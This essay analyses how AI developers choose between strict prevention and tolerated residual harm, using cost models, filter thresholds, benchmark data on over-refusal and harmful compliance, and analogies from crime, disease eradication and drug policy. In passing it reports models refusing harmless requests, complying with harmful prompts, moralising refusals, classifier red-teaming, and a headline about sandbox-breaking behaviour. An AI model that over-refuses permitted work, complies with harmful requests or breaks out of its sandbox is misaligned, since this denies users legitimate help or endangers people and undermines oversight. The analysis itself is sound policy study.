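# Strict prevention or tolerated residual harm: choosing safety policies for AI systems when harm is poorly measured

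## What does it mean to prevent a harm strictly or to tolerate some of it?

A safety policy for an AI system is a set of measures that a developer or a regulator adopts to limit the harm the system does. Examples include a filter that blocks certain requests, a check on who may use the system, and a law that puts duties on its maker. Almost all such measures take money to build and run, and they get in the way of people who mean no harm. Whoever sets the policy therefore has to decide how far to reduce the harm. They can push it close to zero and accept large burdens of this kind, or accept smaller burdens and let some of the harm continue. They could calculate the best choice if they knew how large the harm was, but nobody knows this for most harms from AI, and many cases are missing from the figures that decision makers use.

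Developers already use both approaches. Anthropic, an American company, chose strict prevention for help with biological weapons when it released Claude Fable 5, a large language model (a system that produces text in answer to written requests), in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, caught the queries and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic expected to frustrate many legitimate users, but it went ahead because it thought that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and because harmful and harmless requests in that field look much alike. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work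 on toxic components of snake venom. Someone planning an attack can disguise a request as research of this kind.

Developers treat false statements differently, tolerating some of them. Language models sometimes give a confident answer that is untrue, an error known as hallucination. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reports that the company's GPT-5 model made significantly fewer such errors but still made them. OpenAI released it to the public anyway. A model could avoid these errors entirely by declining every question, but nobody would use it. Declining some questions can still prevent many errors. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini declined 1% of the time, answered 24% of questions correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time, got 22% right and 26% wrong, which is about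 two thirds fewer errors with only two percentage points fewer correct answers.

The errors have persisted. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of a test of factual recall, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and the next lowest is 11%. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a model with 60% correct answers and a rate of 10% would be wrong on 4% of all questions.

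### Definitions

*Strict prevention* aims to bring a harm close to zero and accepts large sacrifices to do so. *Tolerance* limits a harm but accepts that some of it will continue. OpenAI, for example, tolerates some false statements while working to reduce them. Both terms describe what a policy aims at and what its makers are willing to sacrifice, so a policy of strict prevention may still not prevent all of the harm.

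*Baseline harm* is the true yearly harm, in money or cases, that would occur with neither policy in place. *Residual harm* is what remains under a given policy. The *reporting share* is the fraction of true harm that appears in the figures available to the decision maker. Once a policy is running, those figures describe residual harm, and analysts have to reconstruct the baseline.

Filters on AI systems make two kinds of error. *Over-refusal* is refusing a legitimate request, and *harmful compliance* is fulfilling a request that the system should have refused. If a filter cannot distinguish the two kinds of request well, reducing one error increases the other. If the filter gets better at this, a developer can reduce over-refusal without giving up strict prevention. Anthropic claims to have done this. Its August 2026 update cut biology-related handovers to the weaker model by about 85% in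 its own testing, while requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further drop of about 40% in biology blocks between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, with safeguards that the company calls equally robust. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks. Biomedical researchers have a separate route through Mythos, which is the same underlying model without Fable's strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations to apply for access.

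### Frequency, severity and effectiveness

How bad a harm is depends on how often it happens and how much damage each case does. A policy choice also depends on how much of that damage a safeguard would remove. Evidence about one of these three unknowns is little help in estimating the other two.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, keep them apart in a formula for what they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They start with a Value Ratio:

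(number of misuses × average harm per misuse) ÷ (number of legitimate uses × average value per use)

They multiply it by a Targetedness Ratio, which is a measure's effect on misuse divided by its effect on legitimate use. (Their verbal definition inverts this ratio, but their formula and the rest of their argument use the version given here.) If the effects are proportional reductions, the product is the harm prevented divided by the legitimate value lost. If the product is above 1, the measure does more good than damage, not counting the money needed to build it.

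The frequency of AI harms is hard to determine from public records. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of harms and near misses, held more than 1,200 entries by October 2025. But Hoffmann (2025) points out in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that the database depends on journalism, so it overrepresents events that grab attention, and that a single entry can cover several instances of harm. Some harms, such as the effect on education of relying too heavily on AI, rarely occur as incidents.

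Tests measure frequency more directly, but only for the questions they include. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, describes a test by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact. Its researchers put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026, collecting about 7,700 answers. The chatbots were usually right. On some days, several gave 2022 instead of 2025 as the year of England's last major football trophy. Several also gave an out-of-date figure for the weekly support paid to asylum seekers, £8.86 instead of £9.95. A tally of errors counts both mistakes equally, although the football date matters little and the support rate could matter a good deal to someone trying to live on it.

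Severity also depends on what the user does next. In *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O’Laughlin (2026) distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it against another source, and relying on it in a decision, which they say researchers often confuse. A false answer about health wastes a few minutes if the user doubts, checks and discards it, but it can do serious damage if the user follows it. So two chatbots with the same error rate could cause very different amounts of harm.

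Any scoring rule for such errors contains an assumption about their severity, whether or not anyone has argued for it. Artificial Analysis' net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalise unanswered questions. Under that rule, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 and o4-mini −51 on the SimpleQA results above, and a model that never answered would beat both with a score of zero. If a wrong answer instead did half as much damage as a right answer does good, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score +9 and be worth having, even though it made errors just as often.

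Effectiveness is the easiest of the three to test, at least in part. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, runs a benchmark called BioTIER with 542 biology prompts written by experts. A model should refuse the hazardous prompts when they come from general users and answer the rest, which are harmless or borderline. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) finds that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts throughout, while the share of harmless prompts it answered rose from 37% on October 29, 2026, to 57% a week later. This is some independent support for Anthropic's claim that it can reduce over-refusal without letting more hazardous requests through. By contrast, xAI's Grok 4.7 answered 97% to 99% of the harmless prompts, but its refusals of hazardous ones fell from 88.5% to about 80% between early October and early November.

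Grok's filter is far better targeted than Opus's in Anderljung and Hazell's sense, because it refuses far fewer harmless prompts for each hazardous one it catches. But it answers about 20 in 100 hazardous prompts, against 1 in 100 for Opus. Moving from Grok's settings to those of Opus would catch 19 more of every 100 hazardous prompts and refuse about 41 more of every 100 harmless ones. If a refusal removes all the harm or value of a prompt, the stricter setting is the better policy when the harm at stake in the hazardous prompts is more than about 2.2 times the value of the harmless ones (41 divided by 19). BioTIER does not measure this ratio. It also measures refusals rather than prevented attacks, and someone whose prompt is refused may find help elsewhere.

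### A worked example with two policies

The choice is easier to see with round numbers. The following figures are invented, in millions of dollars a year. Strict prevention costs 60, including the value of the legitimate use that it blocks, and leaves 5% of the baseline harm. Tolerance costs 10 and leaves 55%. With H for baseline harm, the total costs are:

- strict prevention: 60 + 0.05H
- tolerance: 10 + 0.55H

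Strict prevention costs 50 more than tolerance and removes a further half of the harm, so the totals are equal when half of H is worth 50. The *break-even harm* is therefore H = 100. Tolerance has the lower total when H is below 100, and strict prevention does when H is above it.

Now suppose the decision maker does not know H and has only a reported baseline harm of 20, collected before either policy began. True harm is then 20 divided by the reporting share.

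| Reporting share | True baseline harm H | Total under strict prevention | Total under tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 61 | 21 |
| 50% | 40 | 62 | 32 |
| 20% | 100 | 65 | 65 |
| 10% | 200 | 70 | 120 |
| 5% | 400 | 80 | 230 |

If half of the harm is reported, tolerance is better, with a total of 32 against 62 for strict prevention. If only a twentieth is reported, strict prevention is better, with 80 against 230. The policies and the reported figure of 20 are the same in both cases. The choice depends entirely on whether more than a fifth of the harm is reported, and the reported figures provide no evidence about that.

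The break-even level of harm depends on how well strict prevention works. If strict prevention left 25% of the harm instead of 5%, it would remove only 30 percentage points more than tolerance for the same extra 50, and the break-even harm would rise to about 167. Strict prevention would then be the better choice only if less than 12% of the harm were reported.

The calculation can also go wrong if the analyst treats the share of cases reported as the share of harm reported, because cases differ in severity. Suppose there are 1,000 cases a year, of which 50 are reported. If the reported cases cost $400,000 each, they add up to the 20 in the example. If the other 950 cost about $21,000 each, they add another 20, and true harm is 40. The figures then include half of the harm but only 5% of the cases. An analyst who divided 20 by 5% would estimate harm at 400 and choose strict prevention, even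 though tolerance is cheaper by 30.

Dividing recorded harm by the share that gets reported fails when there are no recorded cases, because the result is always zero. Yet a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster has an expected cost of $100 million a year, which is exactly the break-even point. The case for blocking help with biological weapons rests on harm of this sort. H then has to be estimated from other evidence, such as tests of what a model can do and judgements about who might use it.

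### What the example leaves out

Real policies come in more than two strengths. Suppose a third policy cost 30 and left 20% of the harm. It would be better than both others for any baseline harm between about 57 and 200, which covers much of the range where choosing between the original two is hard. Whether such a policy is available depends on the harm. Developers can adjust some filters by degrees, as Anthropic has done with its own, but some measures do little unless they are nearly complete.

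The example also assumes that one year's harm doesn't affect the next, and that residual harm is a fixed fraction of the baseline. These assumptions do not fit a harm that spreads. If a fraudster who gets past a safeguard teaches the method to others, this year's residual harm adds to next year's baseline. The example also leaves out learning. Continued use under tolerance can produce evidence about how harmful the use is, and strict prevention may cut off that evidence along with the harm. A safeguard's drawbacks can also change, as they did when Anthropic narrowed its biology filter.

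The estimate of 60 for the cost of strict prevention is less certain than it looks. Developers can count blocked requests, but the count does not show what the blocked work was worth. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. A researcher who gives up on a project because of such a block is unlikely to appear in any incident database. If the true cost of strict prevention were 110, the break-even harm would double to 200, and strict prevention would come out ahead only if less than 10% of harm were reported. Underreporting of harm biases the comparison against strict prevention, while uncounted over-refusal biases it the other way.

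Finally, the totals combine losses that fall on different people. At H = 40, tolerance costs 10 to run and leaves 22 of harm, for a total of 32. Strict prevention costs 60 and leaves 2, for a total of 62. Society as a whole is better off by 30 with tolerance, but the people who suffer the harm are worse off by 20. Unless someone compensates them, they have good reason to object.

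## When is the best level of harm zero, and when is it not?

The worked example had only two policies, but a developer who can adjust a safeguard by degrees can aim for any level of residual harm, including none. Economists usually analyse this choice as Becker (1974) did in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968. Becker asked how many offences a society should permit, which amounts to asking how much it should spend on enforcement. American governments spent more than $4 billion on police, courts and prisons in 1965. Becker argued that a government could cut crime almost at will by convicting nearly every offender and punishing them harshly, but that the extra enforcement might cost society more than it gained from preventing those crimes.

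Becker's measure of social loss adds up the damage from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. The best number of offences minimises this sum. Other things equal, that number is lower for more serious offences, and actual enforcement seemed to follow this pattern. Becker estimated that convictions in America in 1960 amounted to about 58% of known murders and 11% of known larcenies (thefts without force), though he warned that these estimates contained large errors. Even for murder, governments spent well below what it would have taken to convict every offender.

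### Balancing prevention against damage

A simpler version of the model has two costs. Let h be the number of cases a year that remain under a policy. C(h) is the yearly cost of holding harm at that level, including the value of blocked legitimate use, and D(h) is the damage that the remaining cases do. The best policy minimises C(h) + D(h). Preventing one more case is worthwhile as long as it costs less than the damage it avoids, so the best level, if it lies above zero, satisfies

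−C′(h) = D′(h).

The left side is the cost of preventing one more case, and the right side is the damage that case would do. (C′ is negative because tolerating more cases is cheaper.) Prevention usually gets harder as the remaining cases get rarer. Zero can then be the best level only if preventing the last case costs no more than the damage it would do, that is, if −C′(0) ≤ D′(0).

Suppose that C(h) = k/h, so that halving the number of cases always doubles the cost, and that each case does the same damage d. The condition becomes k/h² = d, and the best level is √(k/d). As an invented example, suppose that holding harm to 1,000 cases costs $10 million a year and each case does $10,000 of damage. Then the best level is 1,000 cases, which do $10 million of damage in addition to the $10 million spent on prevention.

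If the harm per case turns out to be 100 times worse, at $1 million, the best level falls to 100 cases, a tenth of what it was. Prevention and damage then cost $100 million a year each. Going down to a single case would cost $10 billion a year and avoid only $99 million of damage. The best level is never zero in this example, but a decision maker who kept tolerating 1,000 cases on the old estimate would lose $1.01 billion a year in total, about five times as much as necessary.

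The formula never gives zero because k/h grows without limit as h approaches zero. This assumption about the safeguard may be false. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 cases, and that the first costs $10 to prevent and each further one costs $10 more than the last. The final case then costs $10,000 to prevent, and preventing all of them costs about $5 million. If each case does $4,000 of damage, the best policy prevents 400 cases and leaves 600. If each does $10,000 or more, the best policy prevents them all. A hundredfold increase in severity would therefore reduce the best level from 600 to zero. Arguing for or against zero requires knowing what the last few cases cost to prevent, which is usually the part of the cost curve with the least evidence.

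Becker argued that the best number of offences would be zero if catching, convicting and punishing offenders cost nothing and every offence harmed others more than it benefited the offender. He subtracted offenders' gains from the harm to others, but many people would refuse to count a fraudster's profits as a benefit. Leaving those gains out makes the calculated damage larger and zero easier to justify, but enforcement still has to be cheap.

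### Conditions that favour zero

Eliminating the last of the harm sacrifices little when a system has almost no legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell give the examples of DeepNude, an app that used AI to remove the clothes from pictures of people, and a model built to strip watermarks from AI-generated images. Making DeepNude worthless does no harm to anyone with a good reason to use it. General-purpose systems are different because people can use the same ability for good or bad ends.

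Zero can also be the best level when the first case causes most of the damage. Suppose someone leaks a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone who has them run it. The weights are easy to copy, so the first leak does most of the damage. Cutting leaks from ten to five prevents very little damage, while cutting them from one to none prevents nearly all of it. The condition −C′(h) = D′(h) is a poor guide here because it only compares neighbouring levels, so the analyst has to compare the totals at each level.

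When damage rises sharply past a threshold, the best level of harm may be at that threshold rather than zero. For example, if fact-checkers can correct 50 false stories a week and damage rises sharply beyond that, the best level may be 50. Staying far below a threshold makes more sense when nobody knows where it is.

Finally, a simple ban can be cheaper than judging each case. Suppose 5% of the requests in some category are legitimate and worth $100 each, and a careful review costs $20 per request. A ban loses an average of $5 of value per request, so it is cheaper than review even if the reviewers never make a mistake.

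Anderljung and Hazell point out, however, that if people know exactly what a rule permits, they can stay just within it and still do harm. This is why tax authorities don't publish the details of how they detect fraud. A developer can leave less room for this by banning a whole subject, as Anthropic did with biology in Fable 5, but the ban then blocks more legitimate work.

### Deciding on a single request

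A developer who runs a request filter makes the same choice one request at a time. Suppose that a request has probability p of being misuse. Let B be the value of answering a legitimate request, and let D now be the damage from answering a single harmful one. Answering gains B with probability 1 − p and loses D with probability p. Refusing gains nothing and loses nothing. Refusing is therefore better when pD is greater than (1 − p)B, which is the same as

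p > B/(B + D).

If a legitimate answer is worth $1 and a harmful one does $99 of damage, the developer should block requests that have more than a 1% chance of being misuse. If the damage is 100 times greater, the threshold falls to about 0.01%. It reaches zero only if legitimate answers are worthless or the damage is infinite.

*OR-Bench* (2024), Cui and colleagues' test of over-refusal, gives the example of a small-shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. If the answer is worth $1 to a shopkeeper and helps a thief steal an extra $4, a model should answer unless more than 20% of the people who ask are thieves. Only the extra $4 counts as harm from the answer, because a thief who can find the same advice elsewhere would steal the rest anyway.

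The formula counts only the missing answer as a loss to the user, but a refusal may also offend them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and found that most models justified their refusals on ethical grounds, often describing the request as wrong. Li and colleagues warn that this may leave users feeling shamed or provoked. They classified the wording of refusals and did not measure how users reacted, so the size of this harm is unknown. If legitimate users suffer this harm and its size is R, the threshold rises to (B + R)/(B + R + D).

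A low threshold can block many legitimate requests when misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the others stops 95 harmful requests and 9,999 legitimate ones. Although the filter classifies about 99% of all requests correctly, more than 99% of those it blocks are legitimate. The next table compares this filter with a stricter setting, also hypothetical, and with blocking everything.

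| Setting | Harmful requests stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked for each additional harmful one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly blocks 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 105 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 5% | 99 | 49,995 | 9,999 |
| Blocks everything | 100 | 999,900 | 949,905 |

The first setting is worth having if the damage from a harmful answer (D) is more than about 105 times the benefit of a legitimate one (B). Anderljung and Hazell's formula gives the same result. If D is 1,000 times B, a developer should stay with the first setting. The stricter setting refuses an average of 505 legitimate requests for each of the 99 harmful ones it stops, but almost 10,000 for each of the four that the first setting doesn't stop. The choice depends on the benefit lost for each additional harmful request stopped, as in the condition −C′(h) = D′(h), rather than on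 the average.

A better filter changes these figures more than any adjustment of the threshold. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen exchanges for dangerous content. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the earlier version raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 per million. The new version adds about 1% to computing costs. It first checks all traffic using the model's internal activity, which takes very little computation, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier.

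Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the new system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, so it blocks at most 500 legitimate requests per million. If it also caught 95 of the 100 harmful requests in the example, it would block about five legitimate requests for each harmful one it caught, and D would only have to be about five times B.

In the paper, testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system, and none of their attacks drew out answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is good evidence of robustness, but it comes from the developer. It is also hard to convert into a share of harmful requests caught, and the paper does not claim a 95% catch rate. A low refusal rate also depends on how much the developer tries to block, and safeguards as broad as Fable 5's will refuse legitimate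 requests more often.

### Do safer models refuse more harmless requests?

If developers could reduce harmful compliance only by lowering the blocking threshold, models that gave fewer harmful answers would refuse more harmless requests. Some earlier research suggests this pattern. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Cui's group that safety-trained models often refuse harmless requests.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested the relationship between over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used four sets of prompts and collected more than 7 million responses, which two language models judged. On the OR-Bench prompts, the correlation between the two behaviors was −0.032, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off and 0 means no linear relationship. They conclude that a model's refusal rate gives essentially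 no information about how it handles harmful prompts.

A few of the models show how widely the results vary:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The results for Llama and DeepSeek look like a trade-off between the two errors. Qwen did well on both, and Airavata, a small model from India, did badly on both.

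The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. With only 21 models, it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.46 to +0.41. It also depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Without Airavata, Al Hasan and Biswas's published error rates give a correlation of about −0.40, a moderate trade-off.

The correlation between the two error rates depends on which models are sampled. A stricter model answers fewer harmful requests but refuses more harmless ones, while a model that is better at telling the two apart makes fewer errors of both kinds. If the sampled models are about equally good at this, differences in strictness dominate and the correlation is negative. If the sample includes weak models, the two effects can cancel out, so the correlation can be near zero even when each model has a steep trade-off.

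The choice of prompts matters at least as much. For the same 21 models and the same judge, the published rates give a correlation of about −0.3 on XSTest, a set of matched safe and unsafe prompts, and about +0.7 on ToxiGen, a set built around hate speech. Airavata refused 41% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but less than 2% of those in XSTest. A single figure seems unlikely to describe the relationship in general.

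The judges also disagreed about what counts as harmful. Across models, their estimates of over-refusal had a correlation of 0.990, but their estimates of harmful compliance had a correlation of only 0.356. One judge found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 0.11% of toxic prompts in ToxiGen, and the other put it at 1.12%. If the disagreement is random error, it makes any real relationship look weaker than it is. By the usual formula for measurement error, a true correlation of −0.5 would appear as about −0.3.

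To see which judge was more reliable, one of the researchers checked 50 cases where the two disagreed, and reported agreeing with the first judge in 47 and the second in 41. These figures can't both be right if the judges gave different labels in all 50 cases.

Despite these problems, the results suggest that many models could reduce both kinds of error. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-32B refused 0.17% of the harmless prompts and gave no harmful answers to the toxic ones. Of the other 20 models, 18 did worse on at least one measure and no better on the other. Their developers need not refuse more legitimate requests to make the first reductions in harm, although better training costs money. The ratio of D to B becomes decisive only when a filter is about as accurate as anyone can make it. Opus 5.5's improvement on BioTIER, described earlier, suggests that the same is true of more recent models.

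The evidence does not show that the problem is nearly solved. Al Hasan and Biswas tested only open-weight models, several of them old, and only in English. Li and colleagues tested 16 models, including recent proprietary ones such as GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that they complied with 21% of the harmful prompts, 17% fully and 4% in part.

Average error rates also don't show which groups the errors affect. Llama-3.1-8B refused about 16% of harmless ToxiGen prompts that mentioned Jewish people, compared with 8.6% overall. Airavata gave harmful answers to 9% of the toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities, about twice its average. A developer who uses one B and one D for everybody would miss these differences.

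### The case for and against restricting capabilities

Besides using filters, developers can limit what people can do with a system by removing data from the model's training, checking who its users are, or declining to release it. Anderljung and Hazell call such measures capability restrictions and compare them with measures that act later. In their account, a person has to gain the ability to misuse AI before doing so. The misuse then causes harm, and society may respond. A government can limit the harm by labelling fake images, for instance, or respond to it by prosecuting the person responsible.

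Their main argument against capability restrictions is that they apply too early to be precise. A developer usually doesn't know why someone wants an answer. A criminal and a security professional might both ask for the most effective ways to hack a network. A court that hears the case later knows whose network it was and what happened to it. Restrictions can also weaken oversight, because academics without access to a model cannot study its dangers. The filters of the time also made odd mistakes, such as when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 rejected a request for an image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

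But later measures are not always enough. Nobody can reliably stop a nuclear missile in flight, and punishing whoever launched it doesn't undo the damage, so governments try to limit who gets the weapons. Anderljung and Hazell think capability restrictions are more likely to be justified when later measures would fail, when the harm is large, and when the restriction can be well targeted.

Legitimate users may gain from restrictions on others. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would receive 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it. Email would then be much less useful, so the first part of the prevention cost is probably negative.

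Toxic chemicals are Anderljung and Hazell's clearest case for restriction. In 2021, two researchers showed that a drug-discovery model could generate more than 40,000 toxic molecules within hours. An attack with such a chemical could happen almost anywhere, and the harm would be hard to limit once it began. Anderljung and Hazell favour filtering the output of these models, with an approval process for researchers who need the blocked results. They think controls outside AI, such as having chemical suppliers screen orders, probably matter even more.

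Phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or other sensitive information, are a harder case. A good phishing email looks much like ordinary marketing, so a filter that blocked phishing would often block marketing too. Anderljung and Hazell suggest looking at what a user does over many requests, which in principle helps a great deal. Suppose that 100 of a million users are criminals, that each user makes three requests, and that the filter flags 95% of criminals' requests and 1% of legitimate users' requests, judging each request independently. It would flag all three requests for about 86 criminals and one legitimate user.

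The errors are not independent. A marketing department whose email triggers the filter one day will probably trigger it again the next, and so will a virologist whose ordinary question about viruses was flagged. Repeated flags are therefore much weaker evidence than the calculation suggests, particularly for people whose normal work looks suspicious.

### Is it irrational to prefer zero?

Some people may want zero even where the calculation favours a higher level. Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, tested this with a questionnaire for American legislators, judges, company executives, environmentalists, economists and experts on waste policy. It described two cities with leaking landfills. The leaks would cause eight cancer cases a year in the larger city, which had 2 million people, and four in the smaller one, which had 1 million. Respondents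 ranked three ways of spending a limited budget. For half of them, the options were:

| Option | Cases left in larger city | Cases left in smaller city | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly clean up both landfills | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Clean up the smaller city's landfill completely | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Concentrate on the larger city | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The complete clean-up prevents the fewest cases, but 42% of respondents did not rank it last. Baron and colleagues call this zero-risk bias. It was most common among legislators, judges and environmentalists, and least common among economists and waste experts.

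Only 11% ranked the complete clean-up first, so the 42% is not the share of people who preferred zero. The others in the 42% ranked it level with or ahead of at least one better option, which might reflect a mild preference for zero or a failure to add up the cases. The other half of the sample saw a version in which all three options prevented six cases. Just 18% of them ranked the complete clean-up first, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random, so they showed no strong attraction to zero.

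The sample was also unrepresentative, since response rates ranged from only 9% to 45% across the groups. Baron and colleagues say a mailed questionnaire cannot reveal why people answered as they did, and they treat their conclusions about bias as tentative.

A preference for zero can be reasonable if people value something besides the number of cases, such as relief from worry. Cleaning up one landfill completely means that the million residents of the smaller city no longer have to think about it, whereas halving the risk in both cities leaves everyone with something to worry about. But the complete cleanup results in one more case of cancer a year than halving both risks. If avoiding a case is worth $5 million, the relief would have to be worth $5 a year to each resident of the smaller city, which is not absurd. A completely clean landfill may also no longer need monitoring, a saving that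 was not included in the questionnaire.

Partly cleaning up both landfills is fairer. Both cities start with four cases per million people. The partial clean-up leaves two per million in each, while the complete clean-up leaves none in one city and 3.5 per million in the other. Residents of the larger city could reasonably ask why they should bear the remaining risk so that others can stop worrying.

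The argument from worry also requires people to know that the risk is gone. After a clean-up, residents can have the soil and water tested. If victims rarely report an AI harm, a year without recorded cases would give people much less reason to stop worrying.

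## When does a halfway policy do worse than either extreme?

In the worked example, a policy between strict prevention and tolerance beat both over a wide range, but the example assumed that one year's harm has no effect on the next. When each case produces further cases, a policy that removes most of the harm may have to continue for ever, because the remaining cases keep producing new ones. The decision maker then spends almost as much each year as it would cost to end the harm.

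Infectious disease is the classic example. Barrett and Hoel (2007), in *Optimal disease eradication*, modelled vaccination over time to find when eradicating a disease is worthwhile. They found that when eradication is feasible, the best programme either vaccinates at a low rate or eradicates the disease. Vaccinating at a high rate without eradicating it is never best. Under special conditions, the best programme either eradicates the disease or does not vaccinate at all.

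A simpler model shows why. Suppose that each infected person would infect five others if nobody were immune (a basic reproduction number, R₀, of 5), and that infection gives lasting immunity. Cases die out once more than 80% of people are immune, because each infected person then infects fewer than one other on average. In general, the threshold is 1 − 1/R₀.

Suppose also that a million children are born each year and that each infection does $100 of damage. If a programme vaccinates a share v of the children, with v below 80%, about (0.8 − v) million people a year still catch the disease in the long run. Suppose the programme costs v² × $100 million a year, so each extra child costs more to reach than the last. Assume that to eradicate the disease, the government has to vaccinate 90% of children for ten years, during which infections do an average of $20 million of damage a year. The last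 column of the table gives the total cost in today's money at 5% interest. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Share vaccinated | Vaccination per year | Damage per year | Total in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80 | 1,680 |
| 50%, for ever | 25 | 30 | 1,155 |
| 79%, for ever | 62 | 1 | 1,332 |
| 90% for ten years, then none | 81 | 20 | 819 |

Vaccinating 79% of children prevents nearly all infections but costs more in total than either vaccinating 50% or eradicating the disease. Whatever the exact numbers, if the last vaccinations below the threshold cost more than the damage they prevent, the government should vaccinate fewer children. If they cost less, it should vaccinate somewhat more until the disease is gone, then stop vaccinating.

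### The elimination dividend

The saving that follows when a harm is gone for good is the *elimination dividend*. Its value depends on the interest rate, because elimination costs money now and saves it later. Suppose that controlling a harm costs 15 a year for ever, counting the damage that remains, while eliminating it costs 100 a year for two years. At 5% interest, with payments at the start of each year, the costs in today's money are:

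- permanent control: 15 + 15/0.05 = 315
- elimination: 100 + 100/1.05 = 195

Elimination saves 120, even though it costs more than six times as much as control in each of the first two years. If the interest rate were above about 8.5%, control would be cheaper.

Abandoning elimination halfway is the most expensive course. A government that spends 100 on it in the first year and then returns to control at 15 a year pays 400 in total. Elimination might also fail despite the government's best efforts. If failure would mean returning to control from the third year, elimination is worth trying only if its chance of success is at least 58%.

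The dividend shrinks if staying at zero costs money. A country that has eliminated a disease may have to keep vaccinating because travellers can bring it back. If staying at zero costs 8 a year for ever from the third year, elimination costs 348 in total, which is more than control costs. In this example, elimination is worthwhile only if staying at zero costs less than about 6.3 a year.

### When the best policy depends on the starting point

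Elimination usually costs more once a harm has spread, so the best policy may depend on how early control begins. Suppose 200 people know a new method of fraud, and finding and stopping each one costs $10,000. If any are not stopped, they will teach the method to others until everyone who wants it has it, and the total harm will be $3 million in today's money.

Stopping all 200 people who know the method costs $2 million, so it is worth doing. Stopping only 100 costs $1 million but merely delays the spread, which brings the total, including fraud losses, to nearly $4 million. If 400 people already knew the method, stopping them all would cost $4 million, and tolerating the fraud would be better.

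With 300 people, elimination and tolerance cost the same. Economists call this threshold a Skiba point. Just below it, the government should spend almost $3 million on elimination, and just above it, nothing.

Models of drug use have similar thresholds. *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Treatment and Enforcement in Illicit Drug Control* (Tragler, Caulkins and Feichtinger, 2001) examines how a government should divide its spending between treatment and enforcement. In the model, if existing users draw in new ones and control begins early, the government should spend very large amounts on both to cut the epidemic short. Otherwise it should only slow the growth, mainly through enforcement at first, and let spending on treatment grow faster over time.

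Caulkins and Tragler (2016), in *Dynamic Drug Policy*, added prevention to the model. Depending on the parameter values, the best policy was to eradicate drug use, to let it grow, or to eradicate it only if control began before drug use passed a threshold. Fairly modest changes, for instance in the perceived social cost of drug use, could change which of these policies was best. Caulkins and Tragler suggest that this may explain why people disagree so sharply about drug policy.

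In the fraud example, suppose 350 people know the method, so stopping them all costs $3.5 million. Tolerance is better if it would cost $3.4 million, and elimination is better if tolerance would cost $3.6 million, but choosing wrongly loses only $100,000 in either case. Stopping half of the fraudsters would bring the total to about $5.2 million, roughly 50% more than either extreme. So near a Skiba point, carrying a policy through matters more than which extreme the decision maker picks. But if the estimate of harm could be wrong by a factor of ten, picking the wrong extreme could be very expensive.

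### Lockdowns during COVID-19

Governments faced a choice of this kind in 2020. *The optimal lockdown intensity for COVID-19* (Caulkins, Grass and colleagues, 2021) models a government that can tighten or loosen a lockdown over time. The government weighs deaths against unemployment and the burden of frequent rule changes. In the model, hospitals have limited capacity, and people comply less as a lockdown continues. At its maximum, this fatigue cancels 45% of the lockdown's effect on transmission.

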